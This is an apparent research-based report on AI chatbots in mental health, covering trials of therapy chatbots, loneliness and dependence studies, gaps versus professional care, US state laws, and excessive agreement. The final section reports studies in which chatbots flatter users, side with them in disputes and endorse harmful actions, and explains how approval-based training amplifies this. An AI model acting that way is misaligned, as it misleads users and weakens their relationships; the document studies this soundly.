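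In a month-long study, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than those who spent less, even after the researchers accounted for where they had started. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though one averaged nearly 28. They chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so a bad month could have caused both the longer conversations and the loneliness.

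People assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier than the open-ended group, by 0.03 points. But they were slightly less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.06 on a five-point scale, even though their preferences had moved furthest towards AI.

These findings are compatible, because the dependence scale measured distress at being separated from the chatbot and feelings of needing it. The woman could decide that ChatGPT is a good place to talk about her sister without minding much if she lost it. The daily prompts also weren't always about problems. On one day, people were told to reflect on what they were most grateful for, which is unlikely to make anyone feel they need the chatbot.

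### Emotional conversations and reliance

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial that compared emotional conversations with conversations about politics. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, assigned 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also adjusted the model internally to create five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that acted like an eager friend.

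People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, on a 100-point scale, than those who discussed politics. Part of that gap is expected, because the scale asked whether people acted on the chatbot's advice and wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, and a debate about government policy gives them little to act on. But the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which the choice of topic alone doesn't explain. People in the emotional group also ended up 7.5 points keener on AI companionship in future.

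Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking a chatbot from wanting it, and they measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended. Of all participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. Emotional conversations produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and combining them with a friendlier chatbot produced one for every 11. But feeling sad at the end of a month-long study is much milder than addiction.

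The growing attachment brought no clear benefit. After four weeks, people who had discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional health of those who had discussed their emotions was no different from that of people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. The second comparison wasn't randomized, but it suggests that the emotional conversations did little good or harm.

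Another study from the institute supports the same conclusion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. According to the title of the paper on that experiment, following the advice didn't improve their well-being. So people could follow a chatbot's advice instead of a friend's even if it is no better.

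Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether taking advice from a chatbot makes people less comfortable asking humans for it. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The chatbot had no information about people in the first group, summaries of earlier conversations for those in the second, and profiles drawn from a questionnaire for those in the third. People in the first two groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while those in the third did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts.

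The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so competes less with people. But participants felt equally close to all three chatbots, which counts against that explanation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and spending five days on topics such as strained relationships might make anybody warier of other people for a while, even without AI.

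### Whether people see less of each other

Preferences and comfort matter less if people keep seeing each other as before. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, people did keep seeing each other as before, but they enjoyed it less (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Some participants discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot that always took their side, and others with one that stayed neutral.

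Participants with the agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they did not spend less time with other people.

A shorter experiment by the same team suggests how substitution could begin. People who had one conversation with an agreeable chatbot were more likely than those who talked to a neutral one to feel that they had already talked about their problem enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that it would take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them (d = 0.18). After half an hour of hearing that her sister was unfair, the woman may see little reason to discuss it again with her friend, who might disagree.

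These results all compare the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one, so they don't show how either compares with using no chatbot. The three-week study did include a group without a chatbot, but its members only completed surveys at the start and the end. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) made the comparison more directly by randomly assigning people to chat daily with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships in this trial, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

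#### Taking the chatbot away

The strongest evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked whether participants were still sending messages to ChatGPT.

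| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Mood and general well-being | No clear effect |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.10, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time.

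Emotional support was only a small part of what people had given up. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. In 7.7% of written answers about their social lives, people in the two-week group described turning to others for things they would normally have asked AI for, such as getting recipes from relatives. If the woman phones her sister about a recipe, they may end up talking about their mother. She could miss that chance to talk about her feelings if she asks ChatGPT for the recipe instead.

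The participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up a technology may expect to feel better without it. The study included only people willing to stop using ChatGPT for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who needed it most. The dropout rate was also higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%). The result is still more persuasive than a survey because people were randomly assigned to the longer break. To test whether chatbots replace other people for emotional support, researchers would need to block only emotional-support conversations and count how often people then confided in someone else.

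### When a chatbot leads to a person

A chatbot can also make people more interested in human help. Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four chatbots on 2,922 people in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*. Each chatbot led the user through one exercise, such as expressing gratitude to a friend or retelling their life as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, these conversations increased interest in seeing a human therapist, even among people who had never seen one or had previously been unwilling to.

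However, people can express interest without spending anything, while an appointment may be expensive, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone booked one. The chatbots also followed exercises from psychological research, and Schöne and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to all emotional support from AI. Still, someone who finds talking about her life less frightening than she expected may well be more willing to talk to a professional. The users in Allem and colleagues' study, who had presumably used ordinary chatbots, were no more likely than others to seek professional help.

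General-purpose chatbots encourage people to see each other. In Fang and colleagues' trial, software classified 23% of ChatGPT's messages to people who typed as mentioning the value of human connection, and 15% as suggesting social activities. Shi and colleagues nevertheless found that preferences moved away from humans over the same month. The reminders evidently didn't prevent this shift. They may have slowed it, but nobody tested ChatGPT without them.

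More specific help might work better. For example, the woman could ask ChatGPT how to begin a difficult call to her sister, and then make the call. If she would otherwise have put off the call, that would be referral, but it would show up only in a study that counted phone calls.

### A notebook can keep people apart too

Someone who keeps a diary may also tell her friends less. If she writes about a quarrel until she feels calmer, she may see no need to mention it to a friend the next day. Shi and colleagues point out that people form, deepen and keep relationships partly by sharing their feelings and asking for support. Writing in private can help her understand the quarrel, but her friend doesn't learn that she is struggling or that he could tell her about his own troubles.

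A notebook is less likely than a chatbot to draw people away from their friends. In Shi and colleagues' earlier experiments, people got more emotional support from a chatbot than they had expected, which probably helps explain why they wanted to use one again. A notebook can't reply, so people who want to be told that their feelings make sense will still want that after they finish writing, and may go to a friend for it.

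Frattaroli found a slight improvement in writers' relationships, which suggests that journaling could bring people closer. None of the longer trials described here included a journaling group, so they can't show whether people who journal confide in others more or less than people who use a chatbot. Li and colleagues' two-week experiment did include one, and journaling had about as little effect on loneliness as using the chatbot.

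## What professional care provides and chatbots lack

A therapist listens, as a friend or a chatbot might, but also has to work out what is wrong, try to treat it and take responsibility for the result. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has now slept badly for a month. The table shows which of nine parts of professional care she could get from a general-purpose chatbot in late 2026, and which from her notebook.

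| Part of care | General-purpose chatbot | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and diagnosis | Partly: it can ask questions but can't examine her | No |
| A plan with a goal and an end | Partly: it can write one if she asks | Only if she makes her own |
| Deliberate challenge | Partly: it tends to reassure instead | No |
| A working relationship | Partly: she may feel understood, but nobody expects her next week | No |
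| Memory across sessions | Mostly | Yes, if she rereads it |
| Monitoring of risk | Partly, and unreliably | No |
| Power to refer or prescribe | No | No |
| Legal confidentiality | No | No, but no company has a copy |
| Accountability for harm | Very little | No |

Few clinicians provide all nine parts of professional care alone. For example, most psychologists can't prescribe medication, and a psychiatrist may have only fifteen minutes with a patient, but each can refer the patient to the other.

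### Working out what is wrong

A woman's month of bad sleep could come from worry about her mother, from depression, from an overactive thyroid or from the start of a manic episode, in which people sleep little without feeling tired. A doctor can ask about all of these, notice that she has lost weight and order a blood test. ChatGPT can ask many of the same questions, but it has only her typed answers, and she may not think to mention the weight loss. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of the mental-health chatbot Kai set it to refuse requests for a diagnosis.

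A course of therapy usually has a goal, such as sleeping through the night or visiting a parent without dread, and a point at which the client and therapist decide whether to stop. Someone could ask a chatbot for a six-week plan and get a sensible one. But nobody would check in week three whether they were following it or whether it was the wrong plan, and they could keep chatting for years without either question coming up.

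Therapists also deliberately disagree with people. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that therapists validate people's feelings but also have to point out unhealthy thoughts and behaviour and help people find better options. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) cites a comparison in which licensed therapists asked further questions to get people to say more, while general-purpose chatbots reassured them too much and gave advice too early. Users can get a chatbot to challenge them more by asking it to, as Chi and colleagues found when they told GPT-5.6 to reply as a therapist.

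Asking a chatbot to challenge you may not be enough, though. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup*, argue that a model told to both validate and challenge tends to validate, because its training favours agreement. They built a breakup chatbot called overit to get round this. At each turn, one request to Anthropic's Claude produces the reply, and a second checks whether the conversation has identified a painful belief (such as "I'll never find love again"), questioned it and considered another interpretation. The conversation can't move past its second phase until the check finds such a belief. The Claude phone app uses a similar model without this check.

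### Relationship and memory

In a good therapeutic alliance, patient and therapist trust each other and work together on the problem. People report something similar with chatbots built for therapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report that users of Dartmouth's Therabot rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with therapists. Students who used Kai, another purpose-built chatbot, found it as warm and competent as other students found their human group therapists.

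These ratings measure how the relationship feels to the patient. A therapist also expects a patient at her appointment, may call if she misses it, and may notice that she has stopped mentioning her sister, whereas ChatGPT usually responds only when she writes to it.

Memory was once an obvious weakness of general-purpose chatbots, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can now carry details from one conversation to the next unless the user turns this off. A chatbot could therefore remind a user who is sleeping badly that she also slept badly before her last depression, as long as she had told it about both. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani says that Kai's memory for recurring triggers and life events helps to keep people using it, and also says, "It's not a therapist."

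### Duties and legal powers

Software screens everything Kai's users write for signs of acute distress. Licensed clinicians review the flagged conversations and can contact the student themselves. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, another 13 times. The trial gave 106 people access to Therabot, so if each safety concern involved a different person, staff stepped in over safety for about one in seven of them.

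ChatGPT may respond to an alarming message with a helpline number, but no clinician follows up. The American Psychological Association has called general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" in crises, according to Varadarajan and colleagues.

A chatbot can explain what antidepressants do and suggest that a user see a doctor, but it can't write a prescription or put the user on a clinic's list.

Therapists must by law keep what patients tell them private, with exceptions such as a danger to someone's life. In American courts, patients can usually also prevent a therapist from testifying about their sessions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT had no comparable protection. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025) quotes a Washington Post report that people had revealed personal information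 to chatbots without realising that the conversations weren't private.

If a therapist's negligence harms a client, the client can sue or complain to a licensing board, which can end the therapist's career. ChatGPT is not licensed, so a user it harms has no such board to complain to. The user could try to sue OpenAI, but the company could answer that it never offered treatment.

Her notebook can't assess her, challenge her or call for help either, but she is unlikely to finish a diary entry thinking that somebody qualified has looked into her case. She might easily think so after half an hour of warm, well-informed replies from a chatbot.

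### The argument that chatbots can stand in for therapy

Someone could accept all of this and still say that most of the nine parts don't matter as long as people get better:

1. Therapy is talk that reduces symptoms.
2. Chatbots reduce symptoms in trials.
3. So chatbots can stand in for therapy.

Describing therapy as talk that reduces symptoms leaves out diagnosis, monitoring and legal duties. A good defense of this description is that anything useful in therapy should show up in patients' symptoms. If a chatbot reduces depression just as much without a treatment plan or a professional relationship, perhaps patients don't need either.

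That reply works for the parts of care that help most patients a little, but not for those that help a few patients a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people with poor sleep use a chatbot, and it fails to notice that 10 of them are becoming manic. If each of those 10 ends up 10 points worse on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire as a result, the group's average score worsens by only 0.1 points. No ordinary trial could detect that difference, and most trials would have excluded those 10 people at the start.

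Evidence that chatbots reduce symptoms also doesn't establish that they can replace therapy. Expressive writing reduces symptoms slightly in trials too, and hardly anyone thinks journaling can replace therapy. To replace therapy, a chatbot would have to help the same patients about as much, for about as long, without doing more harm. Whether trials can show that any chatbot does this depends on what they compared it with.

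### What the trials found

Four trials measured depression on the PHQ-9. Kuta gives about 3.3 points as the smallest change that researchers commonly consider important to patients.

| Chatbot | Participants | Length | Advantage on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | 4 weeks | 3.5 points over a waiting list |
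| Kai | 995 distressed students in Israel | 12 weeks | 2.0 points over a waiting list; no clear advantage over group therapy |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT (Kuta) | 147 English-speaking adults | 3 weeks | 2.7 points (ChatMind) and 2.5 points (ChatGPT) over no treatment |
| Nancy | 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms | 28 days | 2.1 points over ChatGPT; 3.0 points over a waiting list |

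#### Therabot

Therabot has the best result against a waiting list, although a waiting list is easy to beat. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% fall in depression, but some of that would have happened without the chatbot. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* reports that after four weeks, depression scores had dropped by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. The drop on the waiting list was therefore more than 40% of the drop with Therabot.

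Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so he is comparing its patients with those in other studies, who may have been more ill or less keen on the treatment. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial that compares the chatbot with in-person therapy of the same length.

#### Kai

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* compared the chatbot Kai with group therapy. After twelve weeks, Kai's users were less anxious than students in group therapy, scoring 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, and reported greater well-being.

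Shoshani and colleagues' paper on attachment gives before-and-after scores for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. Kai's users improved by 0.9 points on anxiety, while students in group therapy got worse by 1.2 points, as did those on the waiting list. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from the other two groups getting worse. Shoshani attributes some of the distress to prolonged stress and instability in Israel during the trial. Keeping students from getting worse at such a time is a real but small benefit.

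Kai also beat group therapy, but that therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. A licensed psychologist led weekly 90-minute sessions for about 20 students, so an equal share of the time was at most four and a half minutes each. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with the chatbot. The trial is decent evidence that a chatbot that adapts to each user can do more for anxious students than a crowded weekly group, but it didn't compare Kai with individual therapy.

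Kai had no effect on post-traumatic symptoms, which fell slightly and about equally in all three groups. Shoshani takes this as a sign that trauma needs specialised treatment. She may be right, but the trial was a weak test because the students' average score for these symptoms started only slightly above normal and had little room to fall.

Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35% of each group had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up. Among those who responded, Kai's users still had less anxiety than either other group.

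#### ChatGPT

Only two of these trials tested the kind of chatbot most people use. In Kuta's trial, ChatGPT's advantage over no treatment fell short of the 3.3-point threshold. The comparison was exploratory, meaning Kuta hadn't registered a prediction about it in advance or corrected the result for the number of outcomes tested. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final questionnaire. Kuta recruited participants partly through a well-being app from the company behind ChatMind, and most already had a favourable view of AI therapy.

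ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind, the purpose-built chatbot in that trial. But the data are consistent with anything from a moderate advantage for ChatMind to a moderate advantage for ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that they are equally good.

The newer trial, *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned people to Nancy, ChatGPT, an e-book about psychology or a waiting list. Nancy, which runs on a language model specialised for counselling, reduced both depression (d = 0.44) and anxiety (d = 0.35) more than ChatGPT did.

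Subtracting the published differences gives a rough idea of how ChatGPT compared with waiting:

Nancy's advantage over waiting − Nancy's advantage over ChatGPT = 2.95 − 2.13 = 0.82 points

An advantage of 0.82 points could easily be due to chance. It is also compatible with Kuta's result, because that trial was so small that the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.6 points. ChatGPT may well help with depression a little, but these two trials don't establish that it does.

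Nancy beat the e-book by 5.81 points, so by the same subtraction the e-book's readers ended up almost 3 points more depressed than people on the waiting list, who got nothing. A book about psychology is unlikely to do that much harm. Its readers may have been disappointed because they had hoped for a chatbot, and disappointment could also have affected the waiting list and made Nancy look better than it was.

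Participants rated Nancy and ChatGPT as almost equally empathetic, so Nancy's advantage probably came from something other than warmth. This fits the earlier finding from film experiments that sympathy alone doesn't help people recover.

#### A single session about a breakup

Menzel and colleagues randomly assigned 254 adults to either one conversation with overit, typically about 20 minutes long, or questionnaires only. A week later, distress about the breakup had fallen by 9.2 points among overit's users and 3.7 points in the questionnaire-only group (d = 0.70). About a month after the session, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, respectively (d = 0.26).

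Most of the difference disappeared because the group that had only filled in forms caught up. The conversation seems to have sped up a recovery that would largely have happened anyway. A third of participants didn't complete the one-week questionnaire, and those in the forms-only group knew they had missed the treatment.

#### Combining the trials

Meta-analyses show modest and somewhat mixed results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found that chatbots reduced depression across ten studies (d = −0.40) but had almost no effect on anxiety across eight (d = −0.03). Kai's clearest benefit was for anxiety, so chatbots may differ greatly from one another.

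*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an average effect on depression of −0.46, but the confidence interval included zero. It estimated that the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall between −1.50, a very large benefit, and 0.58, a moderate harm. The trials differ so much that their average is of little use for predicting the effect of any particular chatbot.

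The measured benefit of chatbots also depends on the control group. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots helped students more than weak controls did but had no reliable advantage over another conversational program. The benefits may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

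The best evidence that chatbots can substitute for professional care comes from the few trials that compare them with human-led treatment. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes one in which four weeks with Woebot, an early scripted chatbot, reduced depression no less than a group led by a clinician. Groups are cheaper than individual therapy, and many clinics offer them first, so matching one is useful. But in the earlier comparison of AI with peer counsellors, neither treatment clearly beat doing nothing, which shows that two treatments can have similar results because neither had much effect.

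### Who was missing from the trials

The trials mostly left out the people who most need a clinician. The Therabot trial excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidal thoughts, bipolar disorder or psychosis, according to its Veeva listing, *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. The Kai trial excluded students with psychosis, acute suicidal thoughts or severe psychiatric conditions, and anyone already in psychotherapy or on psychiatric medication. The Kuta trial excluded everyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition.

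Researchers had good reason to do this, because an untested chatbot could harm such patients. But it means the results apply mainly to mild and moderate distress. At the start of the Kai trial, the average student scored 7.9 on the PHQ-9, which is in the mild range.

The trials exclude many of the people who now confide in ChatGPT. Most people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so they couldn't have joined the Kai trial.

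### Why Therabot's results don't apply to ChatGPT

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that results for purpose-built chatbots don't extend to general-purpose ones, which have no therapeutic purpose, clinical validation or structured oversight.

Dartmouth's team began work on Therabot in 2019 and trained it on sample therapy dialogues that experts wrote for the purpose. During the trial, the app prompted people to use it every day, and staff checked its replies and were ready to intervene. Any of these could have contributed to the result, and ChatGPT normally comes with none of them, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT would have the same effect.

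Special training can make a model follow a method of therapy much more closely. *TherapyGym* (2026) scored chatbots on a scale that clinicians use to judge whether a session follows cognitive behavioural therapy. Further training raised the average score from experts from 0.15 to 0.57. This improvement in technique does not show that patients recover faster.

A chatbot built for therapy isn't necessarily better than a general-purpose one, and the label means little unless that product has been tested. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a 2024 study in which general-purpose models did better than dedicated therapy chatbots on 67% of the measures of how well they corrected distorted thinking. Scripted therapy chatbots from a few years ago are probably worse at conversation than today's ChatGPT, and most newer ones have little evidence behind them. A review cited in the same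 paper found that only 16% of interventions using language models had undergone rigorous clinical testing.

ChatGPT's models have also become far more capable since these trials. Kuta's participants used GPT-4o between late 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may well give better support, but greater ability doesn't give a chatbot a licence, a duty of confidentiality or a clinician who reads alarming messages.

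### When the alternative is no care

Many people who might use a chatbot have no therapist for it to replace. Nearly half of American adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, and more than 163 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health providers. Kuta cites estimates that only 23% of people with depression in rich countries get minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. Waiting times average more than three months.

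Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If each patient had twelve sessions, a provider giving 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks a year could treat 100 patients a year and would need 16 years to treat all 1,600.

For people who would otherwise get no care, a waiting list is the right comparison, and a chatbot that helps more than waiting does is worth having even if a therapist would be better. This is the strongest argument for chatbots in mental health, but it supports a tested one such as Therabot much more strongly than it supports ChatGPT, for which there is still little evidence of benefit.

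The argument is also weaker for people who could get care but don't seek it. Kuta notes that many people with mental illness think they don't need treatment or prefer to deal with their problems alone. If a chatbot helps them feel well enough to keep avoiding a doctor, it could delay treatment they need. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. Some may have felt better and no longer needed it. But Schöne and colleagues found their structured chatbots made people more interested in therapy, so the effect may depend on what the chatbot does.

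A woman who can't sleep could reasonably use a chatbot while she waits three months for an appointment, but it would be a poor reason not to book one. If she is becoming manic or has begun to think about dying, comparing a chatbot with "no care" is misleading, because she can contact emergency services or a crisis line without waiting three months.

### What professional bodies advise

Professional bodies generally accept AI as an aid to clinicians but not as a replacement for them. In a 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association warns people not to substitute chatbots for care from a qualified professional. Varadarajan and colleagues describe a similar position in much of the research literature, in which AI would start with simple tasks, such as explaining a condition, and gradually take on harder ones, such as helping to plan treatment. Unsupervised treatment would remain a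 distant and risky possibility.

The people who build and test these chatbots are about as cautious. Michael Heinz, first author of the Therabot study, said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Kai's researchers say it is best used alongside other care or as an early form of help. Their caution is more convincing because they have reasons to be enthusiastic about their own products.

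### Who may offer therapy by law

The United States has no federal statute on AI therapy, but several states have passed their own laws since spring 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". It allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and taking notes, but not to talk to clients in their place, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025).

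More states followed in 2026. The details below come mainly from Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026). *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) covers Colorado's law, and *Proposed State AI Law Update* (JD Supra, 2026) covers Maine's.

| State | Date | Main rule | Maximum fine per violation, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | In force May 2025 | Allows mental-health chatbots, which must disclose that they are AI; bans selling what users type | $2,500 |
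| Nevada | In force July 2025 | Bans presenting AI as a therapist or programming it specifically to provide care | $15,000 |
| Illinois | In force August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | $10,000 |
| Maine | Signed by April 2026 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | |
| Rhode Island | In force June 2026 | Almost the same as Illinois | |
| Vermont | Passed June 2026 | Bans AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | |
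| Tennessee | In force July 2026 | Bans advertising AI as a qualified mental-health professional | $5,000 |
| Colorado | In force August 2026 | Bans AI therapy chatbots and limits how therapists may use AI | |

Published counts of states that ban AI therapy chatbots differ because the states' laws differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, whose law only restricts what companies may claim, and leaves out Utah, which allows such chatbots. Idaho has also barred chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. In California, a 2026 bill would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy, according to *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026), but Moen reports that the state's AI-therapy bill was vetoed. Moen works for a company that makes a mental-health app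 and so has an interest in how states regulate its rivals, though Moen's page links to the text of each law.

Other laws cover companion chatbots. Moen counts twelve in eleven states, including New York and California, that require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. These laws provide a small part of what a clinician's monitoring would.

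Whether most of the therapy laws apply to a chatbot depends on what its company offers or claims. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy, so Illinois's act probably doesn't affect people who use it for emotional support. A company that tested a chatbot on depressed patients and then offered it to the public as treatment would run a much greater risk of a fine. The laws may therefore keep better-tested chatbots off the market while people keep confiding in untested ones.

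Legislators still have a good reason to police what chatbots claim to be. A chatbot that calls itself a psychologist encourages people to believe they are already in therapy, and people who believe that may stop looking for a therapist. Utah allows mental-health chatbots under rules on disclosure and privacy, which avoids some of the problem, but its protection for what people type may not cover the general-purpose chatbots most people confide in.

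## Excessive agreement, suicidal crises and delusions

Most treatment trials excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or psychosis, but these people can still use ChatGPT at any hour. A chatbot that agrees with something it should question, or fails to detect a crisis, can be dangerous for them. Excessive agreement also affects people who are only having a bad week, and most experiments so far have studied this second group.

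### Accepting a feeling without endorsing a belief

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister types, "I can't stop crying. She said it to hurt me, and I'm never speaking to her again." A chatbot could reply, "That sounds really painful. Had anything happened that week that might explain why she was so angry?" Or it could reply, "That sounds really painful. She was being cruel, and you're right to cut her off."

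Both replies validate her feeling by treating it as real and understandable. The second also endorses her beliefs about her sister's motive and what to do next, which is excessive agreement because it is based on only her side of one quarrel. Agreeing that she should keep away would be sensible if her sister had hit her.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that a chatbot can contradict someone and still be too agreeable. If someone writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot answers, "You did what's right for you," it rejects her statement but endorses her conduct. The woman's first thought about the quarrel was "I think she's right about me." Assuring her that she already does plenty for their mother would feel kind, but it might stop her from following up a thought that was partly true.

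### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on Reddit posts about personal disputes where other users had judged the poster to be wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as lying to an employer. Most of these models, including GPT-4o, are old, but Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 still endorsed some posters' versions of events.

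The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table compares people who got agreeable replies with those who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
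|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use. Neither a warm tone nor the label changed them significantly, so a chatbot can probably be kind to the woman without making her more stubborn, as long as it doesn't tell her she was right.

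It is less clear that agreement changed people's initial views. In the first two experiments, the other group read that they were in the wrong, so some of the difference between groups may be due to criticism making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than those who used the neutral one.

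An earlier version of Cheng's paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers a possible explanation for why people were less willing to make amends. In an exploratory analysis, the less agreeable replies more often prompted people to think about the other person's perspective. An agreeable chatbot may harm the woman mostly by never asking about her sister's week.

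### How training on approval produces it

The people who rate replies for training can tell whether a reply is pleasant, but they can't see how it affects the user afterward, such as whether a woman is still speaking to her sister a month later.

If they like being agreed with, even slightly, training can turn that mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to side with the woman or to question her, and 60% of raters prefer the reply that takes her side. In one common training method, the ideal result is

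odds of taking her side = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β sets how firmly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as among the raters. If β is 0.1, they are about 58 to 1. Developers also train for other goals, such as accuracy, which can pull the other way.

People tend to prefer agreement when they experience it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

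People give a different answer when researchers ask what they want from a chatbot in general. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of 202 adults with recent mental-health concerns, 87.6% said it was very or extremely important for a chatbot to be honest about its uncertainty and limits. Emotional warmth ranked last of seven qualities. Training a chatbot on what users say they want would therefore produce a different chatbot from training it on the replies they liked.

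### Why the danger grows with severity

If a chatbot wrongly takes the woman's side in an ordinary quarrel with her sister, she may take longer to apologize. Her friends can still correct her, and she can reconsider after a good night's sleep. Someone who is seriously ill may have much less protection against a bad reply.

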